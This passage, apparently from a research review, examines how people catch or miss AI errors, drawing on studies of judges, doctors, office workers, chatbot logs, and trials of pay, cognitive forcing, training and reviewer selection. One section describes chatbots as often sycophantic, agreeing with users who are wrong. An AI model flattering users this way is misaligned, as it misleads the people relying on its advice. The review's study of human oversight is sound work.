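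The workers may not have realised that any score was faulty, either. They heard the call and could look up the family's records in a separate system, so they could judge a case as serious without asking why the score was low. They seem to have used the algorithm alongside their own assessment. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the calls that belonged in the "mandatory" category, up from 58%.

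De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that these workers had access to the original records and had learned the job before the algorithm arrived. It is still unclear whether people who start work with the algorithm already in place would do as well.

### Too few overrides or the wrong ones

The experiments with doctors seem to support overriding AI more often, and the records of judges and managers seem to support doing so less often. These findings are compatible because it matters which advice people reject, as well as how much. The mammogram readers rejected too few wrong suggestions. The judges overruled the algorithm often enough, but usually in the wrong cases.

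The judges also had fewer chances to improve on the algorithm by overruling it. About 86% of the defendants it recommended releasing would have committed no misconduct, so jailing one of them was usually a mistake unless the judge had strong evidence of danger. In the experiments by Dratsch and by Qazi, 30% to 50% of the suggestions in the test cases were wrong. Doctors could in principle spot these errors from the image or the case notes, whereas judges could not look up whether a defendant would turn up in court.

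De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found excessive trust in machines mostly in tasks with a right answer to find, such as diagnosis, and excessive distrust mostly in predictions of what people will do. So the contrast between doctors and judges may have more to do with their tasks than with their professions.

None of these records can show whether the traits that mattered in the Wharton experiments also matter at work. Hoffman and colleagues' data include applicants' results on a test of cognitive skills and personality, but no such results for the managers. Angelova and colleagues had data on the judges' careers, demographics and survey answers about bail, but no measure of their reasoning ability, need for cognition or trust in the algorithm. The judges clearly differed in how well they overruled the algorithm, and the differences lasted, but the cause is uncertain. The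 habits that separated them, such as overreacting to a recent violent case, could come from weaker reasoning, a different temperament or something else.

Adding a reasoning test and a trust questionnaire to such a study would help, but 62 judges is a small sample. Researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a link between a trait and measured performance only if the correlation were about 0.35 or higher, and noise in the performance estimates would weaken the observed correlation.

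## Surveys and usage records: who says they check AI output

The records of judges and managers show which recommendations they overruled, but not how they think or how much they trust machines. Researchers can ask about both in surveys, which can also cover ordinary work where nobody has planted an error. Office workers report less critical thinking when they are confident in the AI and more when they are confident in themselves. But these are self-reports, and nobody checked whether the AI had made a mistake. Logs of chatbot conversations don't depend on memory, but they leave out checking done elsewhere.

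### Office workers describe their own tasks

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three tasks they had done with AI, and the researchers kept 936 examples. For each task, people said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. Two final questionnaires measured how much they reflect on their work and how much they trust AI in general.

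Workers reported critical thinking in 59% of the tasks. The odds ratios below come from the researchers' model, which includes all five ratings at once.

| Rating | Odds ratio for reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI for this task, per point | 0.50 |
| Confidence in doing the task alone, per point | 1.30 |
| Confidence in evaluating the output, per point | 1.36 |
| Tendency to reflect on work, per standard deviation | 1.68 |
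| General trust in AI, per standard deviation | 0.99 (uncertain) |

A worker who reports critical thinking in 59% of tasks would report it in about 42% if their confidence in the AI were one point higher.

The result for general trust seems to contradict the Wharton experiments, in which trusting people followed more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ratings for each task already accounted for most of what general trust could explain. If trusting people are more confident in AI on most tasks, and that confidence makes them think less critically, the model's estimate for confidence includes the whole effect.

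### What workers count as critical thinking

Critical thinking had a broad meaning in this survey. Some people counted setting a goal before opening the chatbot, rewording a prompt, or changing the tone of an email. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 respondents described comparing the output with other sources, and 23 described checking the sources the AI cited. One nurse checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. The true numbers are probably higher, since people could check the output without mentioning it.

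Workers also explained what kept them from thinking critically. The most common reason, given by 83 people, was that they trusted or relied on the AI, while 58 had trouble judging its answers, often because they didn't know the subject, and 44 lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota said they had little time to think about the results. Another worker left verification to a different part of the marketing team. Several of these reasons have more to do with the job than with the person, so someone who rarely checks AI output in one job might check it carefully in another.

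### Why reported checking does not show who catches errors

Workers can't report errors they missed, and Lee and colleagues did not assess the AI's output themselves. People who check more often also don't necessarily catch more errors. Suppose Gita checks 90% of an AI's output but recognises only 20% of the errors she looks at, while Hugo checks 40% and recognises 80%. If the errors are spread evenly, Gita catches 18% of them and Hugo catches 32%, but Gita would look more careful in a survey. Some workers may also have been right to check less, because the AI was reliable on that task.

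As in the Wharton experiments, people rated the AI after using it, so a good answer could have both raised their confidence and left them little to criticise. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some participants confused spending less effort with thinking less critically, often when satisfied with the AI's response. They also showed everyone examples of critical thinking at the start, such as checking that code was accurate. This made the question clearer but may have encouraged people to say yes.

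People's accounts of their own AI use can be wrong too. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group whether they would prefer to do simple tasks alone or with AI, and gave another group the same tasks with a chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, while the second used it for 47%. Because the groups were different people, the experiment can't show how badly any individual misjudged their own habits. It also measured use rather than checking, though people answering a survey about checking rely on the same kind of self-knowledge.

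### People who know less about AI are keener to use it

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people with lower AI literacy were generally more willing to use AI or let it do things for them. The first study compared countries using an index of AI skills, and the other six measured AI literacy with knowledge tests.

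In one study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores rated AI as less capable and feared its effects on humanity more. But they were more likely to find it magical and to feel awe, which Tully and colleagues think explains their enthusiasm. Someone who knows that a chatbot can write a sympathetic message without feeling sympathy may be less impressed by it.

People who knew more about AI were less willing to leave it tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, but more willing to leave it tasks that don't, such as checking sources for a news outlet.

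None of these studies measured whether people caught errors. The closest was a survey that asked 234 undergraduates how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments. Answers ranged from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its text as written), with 4 meaning they would check the facts before submitting the text. Answers averaged about 0.2 points higher for each standard deviation lower in literacy. But the scale mixes willingness to use AI with willingness to check it, and the average doesn't show how many students would skip checking.

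The evidence is also weaker for chatbots than for other tools. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the study in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI. For image generators, health apps and other tools that don't mainly write text, each additional standard deviation of literacy was associated with about one-third lower odds of having used one. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was significant with the original study's adjustments (p = 0.01) but not after adjustment for age, income and other traits (p = 0.39). A link may therefore exist, but the evidence for it depends on the method.

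### Higher scores and inflated self-estimates

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) found no sign that people who know about AI are better at judging what they achieve with it, even if they are less impressed by it. In the first study, 246 people answered 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. People who had taken the test without AI in earlier research averaged 9.5.

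In a second study, 452 people worked with or without ChatGPT, and the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-estimates.

| Group in the second study | Right answers out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores without making them better at estimating those scores. It didn't clearly make them worse at it either, although higher scores left less room to overestimate. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) argues that AI improves people's work faster than their understanding, and that people judge themselves by their work. This would explain why estimates rose along with scores. Koch also suggests that the gap between estimates and scores grows, but the second study doesn't support this.

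People's confidence in an answer was only a slight guide to whether it was right. In the first study, confidence averaged 82% on right answers and 77% on wrong ones. A typical participant was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire in which people rated their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical skill with it. People who rated their technical understanding higher did not score any higher, but they overestimated their scores more, by about 0.8 of a question for each standard deviation (a correlation of 0.21). The other two ratings had no reliable link with overestimation, and none of the three predicted how well people's confidence distinguished right answers from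 wrong ones.

### How knowledge can reduce awe but not overconfidence

People can feel little awe at AI and still be overconfident about their own performance with it. A programmer who knows how language models work may find them unremarkable, yet believe that this knowledge helps in writing good prompts and spotting bad answers. But on a law school question, the error may lie in the logic of the argument, and knowing how a model generates text doesn't help someone work out which of five options follows from a paragraph about lie detectors.

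The two sets of studies also measured AI literacy differently. Tully and colleagues counted right answers on a test, while Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate themselves. Someone who tends to overrate their abilities could overstate both their technical understanding and their test score, and this alone would produce a correlation. People also filled in the literacy questionnaire after working with ChatGPT, so feeling successful may have made them feel knowledgeable. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Testing that would require measuring people before and after a course.

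### People who said they checked their answers

Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how they had used ChatGPT. They judged that 59% had relied on it heavily, copying in the questions without examining the answers critically. Another 22% said they had used it to check their own answers.

The published figures allow a rare comparison of reported checking with accuracy, but they are inconsistent. They list an average score of 10.5 for people who verified their own answers, well below the 13.0 for those who relied on ChatGPT. However, the scores listed for all the groups average 12.5, while the reported average for the whole sample is 13.0. Swapping the checkers' score with that of a small group whose answers were unclear raises the average to 12.9, so the two scores may have been switched. If so, the checkers averaged 13.3, hardly more than the people who copied ChatGPT. ChatGPT averaged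 13.65 on its own, so checking had to be quite selective to beat copying.

In the first study's chat logs, about three-quarters of the 11,944 prompts were mostly copies of the questions. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. The first study's average was 2.4 prompts per question, so a minority must have sent many more.

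### What conversation logs record

Logs of ordinary use are much larger. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. It looked for 11 behaviours that the company considers signs of skilled use, including questioning Claude's reasoning, checking facts and pointing out missing context.

In 86% of the conversations, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one, which Anthropic calls iteration. These conversations were 5.6 times as likely as the rest to include a question about Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* puts the difference at 14.7 percentage points. These figures imply that users questioned Claude's reasoning in about 18% of conversations with iteration, 3% of those without and 16% overall, so by this measure most conversations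 contained no visible challenge to its reasoning. For pointing out missing context, the same calculation gives 23% with iteration, 6% without and about 20% overall.

Iteration may not cause the questioning. A longer conversation gives a user more chances to do everything on the list, and a difficult task could prompt both. Users can also iterate without checking, as they seem to do when Claude produces a document, an app or code. In the 12% of conversations where it did, iteration was 9.7 percentage points more common than in the others, but users were less likely to question the reasoning (by 3.1 points), check facts (3.7 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points).

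Perhaps users are less likely to doubt a product that looks finished. But Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen, and that users may test the product elsewhere. Running the code and seeing it fail is a more thorough check than asking Claude to explain it.

The logs miss this kind of checking, along with web searches, questions to colleagues and comparisons with what the user already knows. For example, they would not show that the nurse consulted her hospital's guidelines. The logs also leave out conversations with only one exchange, in which a user takes the answer and leaves. Anthropic counted conversations and did not measure users' traits, so the results can't show what kind of person questions an AI. They also don't show whether Claude's answers were correct, either when users questioned them or when they didn't.

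### Where the surveys and experiments agree

Surveys and experiments agree most closely on confidence in AI. *The Decision to Verify*, which used a browser extension to record what people did, also found that trust in chatbots was related to checking. This makes it less likely that Lee and colleagues' result comes only from how people describe themselves. A general trust score is still a rough guide to what people do, since participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues often followed a chatbot they rated poorly.

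Self-confidence looks more useful in the survey by Lee and colleagues than in the experiments. Workers who felt able to do a task reported more critical thinking, but overconfident people in the photograph experiment by Caplin and colleagues gained less from the AI's correct answers. The survey did not measure actual skill, so it could not separate workers who knew their subject from those who only thought they did.

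The findings disagree most clearly about reflective people. A tendency to reflect was strongly linked to reported critical thinking at work, while need for cognition, a related trait, had almost no correlation with how well programming students handled right and wrong advice. People who see themselves as thoughtful may describe their work as thoughtful too. They may also actually check more but know too little about the subject to find the errors.

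## Trials of training, incentives and interface changes

Researchers have run trials to find out how employers could get workers to catch more of an AI's errors, because surveys can't show this. They randomly gave some people money, a different interface or training. Several of these changes made people reject more wrong advice, but there is much less evidence that they made people better at telling wrong advice from right. Some of the trials could not have shown such an improvement because nearly all the advice in them was wrong.

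In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment on richer displays of AI advice, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. The richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

### Paying for right answers

Shaw and Nave's Study 3 combined pay with feedback, so it could not show the effect of pay alone. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro tested payment, apparently without telling people which answers were right. Their five experiments had 3,132 participants.

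Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say "I don't know". The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered the questions wrong. In the first two experiments, which offered no pay for accuracy, people without the AI said "I don't know" 36% and 44% of the time, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could consult it.

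In the other three experiments, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The AI's advice was available on request in Studies 2 and 3 and appeared automatically in Study 4.

| Group | Declined, no pay | Declined, pay | Right, no pay | Right, pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Study 2, AI | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
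| Study 3, no AI | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 3, AI | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4, no AI | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Study 4, AI | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Payment made people consult the AI less. In Study 3, for example, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payment. They also seem to have overridden more of the advice they saw. In Study 4, people with the AI could not avoid seeing its answers, but payment still doubled their accuracy. The accuracy of people without the AI stayed the same.

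The paid participants still did badly. Under these rules, declining a question costs nothing, and answering is worthwhile only for someone with a better than even chance of being right. People with the AI and pay in Study 3 got about 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, so they lost an average of 6 cents per question. People with pay but no AI lost about half a cent per question.

Confidence may explain why money didn't help more. In Study 2, people who were paid and had the AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 38 for those who were paid but had no AI. Someone who is 74% sure should answer under these rules. A bigger reward might not have changed this, because money gives people a reason to act on their doubts but doesn't make them more doubtful.

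The experiments can't show whether payment made people better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, because almost all the advice was wrong. The researchers also didn't record whether people looked answers up elsewhere. People who use better chatbots had some reason to trust this one, since newer models such as GPT-5.5 often got most of the same questions right.

### Making people think first

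Cognitive forcing adds a step to a task, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, to interrupt quick judgments. Doctors used such steps to avoid diagnostic errors before researchers applied them to AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions, in which people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

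The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The designs also included one that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one with no AI. Each person worked with two of the designs.

When the AI was wrong and its suggestion appeared immediately, people chose the AI's ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With forcing, they chose the AI's ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time, still well below the 49% that people got right without any AI. Forcing made no difference to accuracy across all the questions (57% with it, 56% without).

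These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right. There were three times as many of these as questions it got wrong, so the small loss on them cancelled most of the large gain on the others. In signal detection terms, d' rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and c moved from about −0.5 to −0.2. Forcing therefore seems to have made people more sceptical and also slightly better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, though these estimates are rough.

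*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested similar designs with a much more accurate AI. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and the AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. In an experiment with 80 people, overall accuracy did not differ reliably between advice given on request and advice shown automatically. When advice was on request, participants asked for it on only 27% of the pairs. When the AI was right, they were slightly less accurate with advice on request than with automatic advice.

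In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but saw a score for how similar the faces were only if they asked for it. People who asked for the score were less likely to follow the verdict, which helped them avoid some errors but also led them to reject right answers. Kokje and colleagues think that these people asked because they already doubted the AI and that seeing the score did not remove their doubts.

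The third experiment had 86 participants and compared advice shown immediately with advice shown only after the participant had given a different answer. The table shows errors as a percentage of all pairs.

| Type of error | Advice shown immediately | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer when the AI was right | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Agreed with the AI's wrong answer after seeing it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
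| Made the AI's mistake first, so saw no advice | not applicable | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

People who answered before seeing any advice ended up agreeing with a wrong AI slightly more often than those who saw the advice immediately, in 2.82% of cases compared with 2.12%. The overreliance rate for answering first falls to 0.90% if it leaves out cases in which people made the same mistake as the AI and therefore never saw its advice. There was no sign that answering first improved discrimination, since d' calculated from everyone's final answers was about 2.0, compared with 2.1 for immediate advice. The overall gain of less than one percentage point was not statistically significant.

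People did fairly well when they had already answered and then learned that the AI disagreed. These figures imply that they switched to right advice about 59% of the time and to wrong advice about 16% of the time. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the rates were 34% and 20%. Still, people who answered first rejected right advice about four times in ten, which is a serious drawback when the AI is right more than nine times in ten. Only three of the 40 pairs in each condition had a wrong prediction, so the results for wrong advice are less certain.

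### Feedback on how people use AI

Another approach is to tell people how they have been using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people in the UK practise arithmetic with fractions and then take a six-question test without AI. During practice, most could ask an AI assistant for guidance, an intermediate result or the whole answer, while 146 had no assistant.

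After each exercise, some people received short messages about how much of the work they had handed to the assistant and what this meant for their practice. Maier and colleagues call this metacognitive feedback because it is meant to help people monitor their own thinking. Some people, including some who received these messages, earned fewer points for a right answer the more help they had asked for.

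People who got the messages asked for the whole answer on about 11.5% of the exercises, compared with 16.5% for people who had the assistant but no messages. They also scored higher on the test, 65.5% compared with 60%. Both differences were narrowly significant in the researchers' planned one-sided tests. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio on the test runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1, the value for no effect. People who had practised without AI scored 65%, so the messages may have prevented a loss of skill but did not produce a gain.

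The points had no monetary value. They made people use the assistant less overall, but did not reliably reduce requests for whole answers or raise test scores. As in the film experiments, a reward discouraged people from asking the AI, but here asking for guidance could have been useful.

The assistant was set up to give correct answers, so the experiment did not measure whether people rejected wrong advice. It is relevant to overriding only indirectly, through people's ability to do the task themselves. The messages did not measurably improve how well people predicted their scores or knew which of their answers were right. The test came straight after practice, so the experiment did not show whether the benefit would last.

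### Practising with an aid that fails

People can also learn about a machine's errors by seeing it fail during training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students on a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid was supposed to raise an alarm when something broke, diagnose the fault and suggest a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only about half of the 23 in the analysis saw it fail in training, when it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. An experimenter then told these students how many faults they had detected.

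The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The first time it failed to raise an alarm, 80% of those who had only received the warning overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen it fail in training. The next time, the figures were 22% and 18%. Most of the warned students seem to have learned from the first failure what the others had learned in training. Learning this way would be riskier in a hospital than in a simulator, because the first missed fault could harm a patient.

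The practice did not help with other kinds of failure. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. These results conflict with Foroughi and colleagues' suggestion that people form one level of trust for a whole system. They also suggest that someone who practises spotting a chatbot's invented quotations may not get better at noticing what it leaves out.

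In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested how 88 students responded to false diagnoses from an automated aid. All had first passed a test of their ability to manage faults by hand. Half saw the aid make a false diagnosis at the start of the session. When it made a false diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had not seen it fail before.

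In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen the early failure checked 97% of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis, while the others checked 92%. This difference lasted the whole session, but the students did not differ reliably in how long they took. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also found that failures affected users more than good experiences with an aid did.

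This kind of practice is more likely to improve discrimination than a general warning not to trust the machine. A student who checks the readings will usually find that a correct diagnosis fits them, so extra checking need not make students reject more correct advice. But checking helps only if people pay attention to what they find. Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, five had looked at all the readings that contradicted it, and four of those five seem not to have properly taken the readings in.

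*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The later result from Reichenbach and colleagues fits this if "prevented" means eliminated, since some students who had experienced failures still followed the wrong diagnosis. Their task made failures unusually easy to see, because a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. A chatbot gives no such signal, so its users may learn much less from its errors, like the participants who got no feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

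### Courses in AI literacy

Teaching people about AI's weaknesses is easier than building a system that makes errors at planned times, but a course can increase what people know, or think they know, without changing what they do. In Qazi's trial, flawed advice still lowered the scores of doctors who had received AI training.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* tested a course in which people learn how a language model works by playing the part of one in training. Afterwards, the 141 people who took it rated their AI literacy a little more than half a standard deviation higher than the 133 people in a comparison group did. Trust in AI seems to have fallen by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because the comparison material also discussed AI's limits. The higher self-ratings aren't clearly an improvement, since Fernandes and colleagues found that people who rated their technical understanding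 of AI higher overestimated their test scores more.

Behaviour is better evidence than self-reports. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) gave middle-school students a two-hour workshop on using language models and compared them with a control group. The workshop changed how students used a model for a science task, at least in the short term. Students in the control group struggled to write good prompts and to challenge unsatisfactory answers. The paper recommends measuring what students do as well as what they say about themselves. Writing better prompts and challenging more answers are useful habits, but students may do both without getting better at rejecting wrong answers and keeping right ones.

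Training can also improve the advice people receive. Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with users even when the users are wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank options in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The participants did this before and after training in writing prompts, which was either general or focused on sycophancy.

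After the training, the assistant copied people's wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, but the training did not stop errors from carrying over. Everyone received some training, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The result also reflects the questions people asked more than their ability to judge the answers. Better questions leave fewer errors to catch, but people may still miss the ones that remain.

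### Training people to judge their own certainty

In the photograph experiment by Caplin and colleagues, better-calibrated people gained more from AI. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether improving people's calibration changes how they use advice. In its final study, 117 people predicted others' incomes, first alone and then with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. Beforehand, 57 of them practised with feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

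People who received this feedback were better calibrated in the main task. They rejected correct advice less often but did not follow wrong advice significantly less often. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever of the two was more confident. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide, and increased them when the AI was confidently wrong or was right but unsure. When they initially disagreed with the AI, their final answers were not reliably more accurate than the other group's.

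The trained group had higher final accuracy, but they were also more accurate before they saw any advice. Their initial accuracy of 78% was already above the AI's. The feedback session gave them practice that the comparison group did not get, so they may simply have become better at predicting incomes.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, a November 2026 study, tested whether people can learn calibration by watching an AI. In the study, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images with feedback, then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally judged images without feedback or AI.

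During practice, all three groups saw predictions from the same AI. One group saw cautious probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy, another saw more certain probabilities that matched it, and the third saw only the AI's answers. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041 (0 is perfect). To be well calibrated, an AI that is right 94% of the time has to report near certainty, which sets a poor example for novices who are right about 70% of the time and already overconfident.

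Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in every group, with no clear differences between them. The people who saw cautious probabilities seem to have learned mainly to be less certain overall, not to recognise which of their judgments to doubt. This should make overconfident people more willing to accept an AI's corrections, but possibly also its errors.

The final test gave people no advice to accept or reject, so the study doesn't show whether this training changes how people use AI.

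### Who benefits from these changes

An intervention that works on average can still do little for the people who need it most. To check for this, Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' need for cognition with four questions and split them at the median into high and low groups. The table covers only meals the AI got wrong, and compares the forcing designs with showing suggestions immediately.

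| Result | High need for cognition: immediate | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: immediate | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more. They based this mainly on the bottom row, where only the high group's improvement was statistically significant. But they tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. The high group's gain was about 6 percentage points larger, with a standard error of roughly 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups improved significantly at choosing the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points.

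Across all the questions, people with a low need for cognition chose the right ingredient 44% of the time, compared with 67% for the high group. They followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often, as the top row shows, but they more often chose some other wrong ingredient. An employer who looked only at how often people disagreed with a faulty AI would have preferred the less accurate group.

In the fractions experiment, each extra point of need for cognition was associated with roughly half the odds of asking for the whole answer (odds ratio 0.52), and each extra point of confidence in doing the task without AI with about a third of the odds (0.32). Both traits were also associated with higher test scores. Trust in AI was not reliably linked to either outcome, though a moderate link with asking is still possible (odds ratio 1.26, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.84). In the Wharton experiments,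 by contrast, trust clearly predicted who asked the chatbot.

None of these traits measurably changed how well the feedback messages worked. This is only weak evidence that the messages worked equally well for everyone, because the average effect was barely significant and detecting a difference in effects between groups takes a much larger sample. Maier and colleagues found better evidence in how people used the assistant. About 40% of those with the assistant asked for a whole answer at least once, whether or not they received the messages. But after doing so, people without the messages asked for the next whole answer 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with them. The feedback seems to have mainly reduced repeated requests, which came from the people getting the least practice.

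## Choosing who should check AI output

An organisation could choose people who already catch more AI errors, instead of using pay, feedback or training to change how people check. Nave has suggested that companies may one day consider a job applicant's tendency to surrender to AI. Choosing by a reasoning test or a trust questionnaire would probably help only a little, unless the organisation could turn away most candidates. A sample of the real work with planted errors should be a better test, provided the organisation also counts how often candidates reject right answers.

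### How much a test could gain

The expected gain from choosing people by a test is

gain = r × i × s

where r is the correlation between test scores and the share of errors people catch, i is how far the chosen people's average test score lies above that of all candidates, in standard deviations, and s is the standard deviation of the share of errors caught.

Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with catching errors and an organisation chooses the top half of candidates on that trait. On a bell curve, the top half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain in catching errors is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24 standard deviations. If the share of errors caught has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across people, the gain is 6 points, which would raise an average of 40% to 46%. This example is hypothetical. Pitts and colleagues found a spread of about 25 points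 among programming students, but nobody has established a correlation of 0.3 for catching errors at work.

The gain grows if the organisation can be choosier or has a better test:

| Share of candidates chosen | Their average test score (standard deviations above the mean) | Gain if r is 0.3 | Gain if r is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.80 | 6 points | 10 points |
| A quarter | 1.27 | 10 points | 16 points |
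| A tenth | 1.75 | 13 points | 22 points |
| A hundredth | 2.67 | 20 points | 33 points |

In the third study by Shaw and Nave, pay and feedback together raised the share of wrong AI answers that people overrode by 22 percentage points. To get the same gain by selecting people on a measure that correlates 0.3 with overriding wrong answers, an organisation would have to choose fewer than one candidate in 200.

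The comparison is rough, though. The 22 points cover only the puzzles on which people asked the chatbot. Across all the puzzles with wrong advice, including those on which people didn't open the chat, accuracy rose by 15 points, from 30.7% to 45.5%. People with pay and feedback also solved more puzzles without the chatbot, so some of the gain didn't come from how they treated its advice. Employers also usually can't give immediate feedback, because if they already knew the right answers, they wouldn't need anyone to check the AI's.

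An organisation could both choose people by test and pay them for accuracy, but it couldn't count on gaining 28 points. The test would add less if pay and feedback mostly help people whom the test would have rejected.

### Where a small gain is worth having

Selection makes most sense where a few people check many important outputs. Suppose a hospital group has 30 qualified candidates for three posts reviewing AI-written reports. If the reviewers see 10,000 reports a year and 2% contain a serious error, there are 200 errors to catch. With the same correlation of 0.3 and spread of 25 points, choosing the three highest scorers would catch about 26 more errors a year than choosing at random. That gain is well worth giving 30 short tests. Differences in skill among bail judges persist, which suggests that the benefit could also last for years.

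The case is weaker for ordinary users. A company where everyone uses a chatbot can't replace half of its staff, and skilled reviewers can't catch errors that other employees act on before review.

If an organisation doesn't have enough AI licences for everyone, high scorers may also be the wrong people to give them to. In the photograph experiment by Caplin and colleagues, less able people who judged their own ability accurately gained the most from the AI. More able people were still more accurate with it, and accuracy matters more than improvement when choosing a reviewer. An organisation could also try to teach people to judge their own ability accurately before screening for that skill.

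### Screening for distrust

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor in the Wharton experiments, but reviewers chosen because they distrust AI may reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 6 percentage points more of the errors find six more. If they also reject 1 percentage point more of the correct outputs, they wrongly reject nine more. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, choosing these reviewers has made things worse. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, sceptics caught more wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones.

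Another weakness of questionnaires is that people can fake their answers when a job depends on them. Participants in a study have little reason to lie about a statement such as "I can rely on this system to give correct answers", but applicants for a post checking AI output can guess which answer the employer wants. They can also claim to enjoy hard problems when a questionnaire measures need for cognition.

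A timed reasoning test is harder to fake, but candidates can practise for it, and the best-known reflection puzzles are widely available online. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), which introduces a quick measure of reflective reasoning, cites a study titled *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures*, but having seen a puzzle before is different from having memorised the answer to get a job. Another study it cites links cognitive reflection to how well people's real decisions turn out, but finds that cognitive reflection adds nothing to what their personality and usual way of deciding already predict. If that holds for reviewing AI output, the puzzles may add little to what an employer can learn in other ways.

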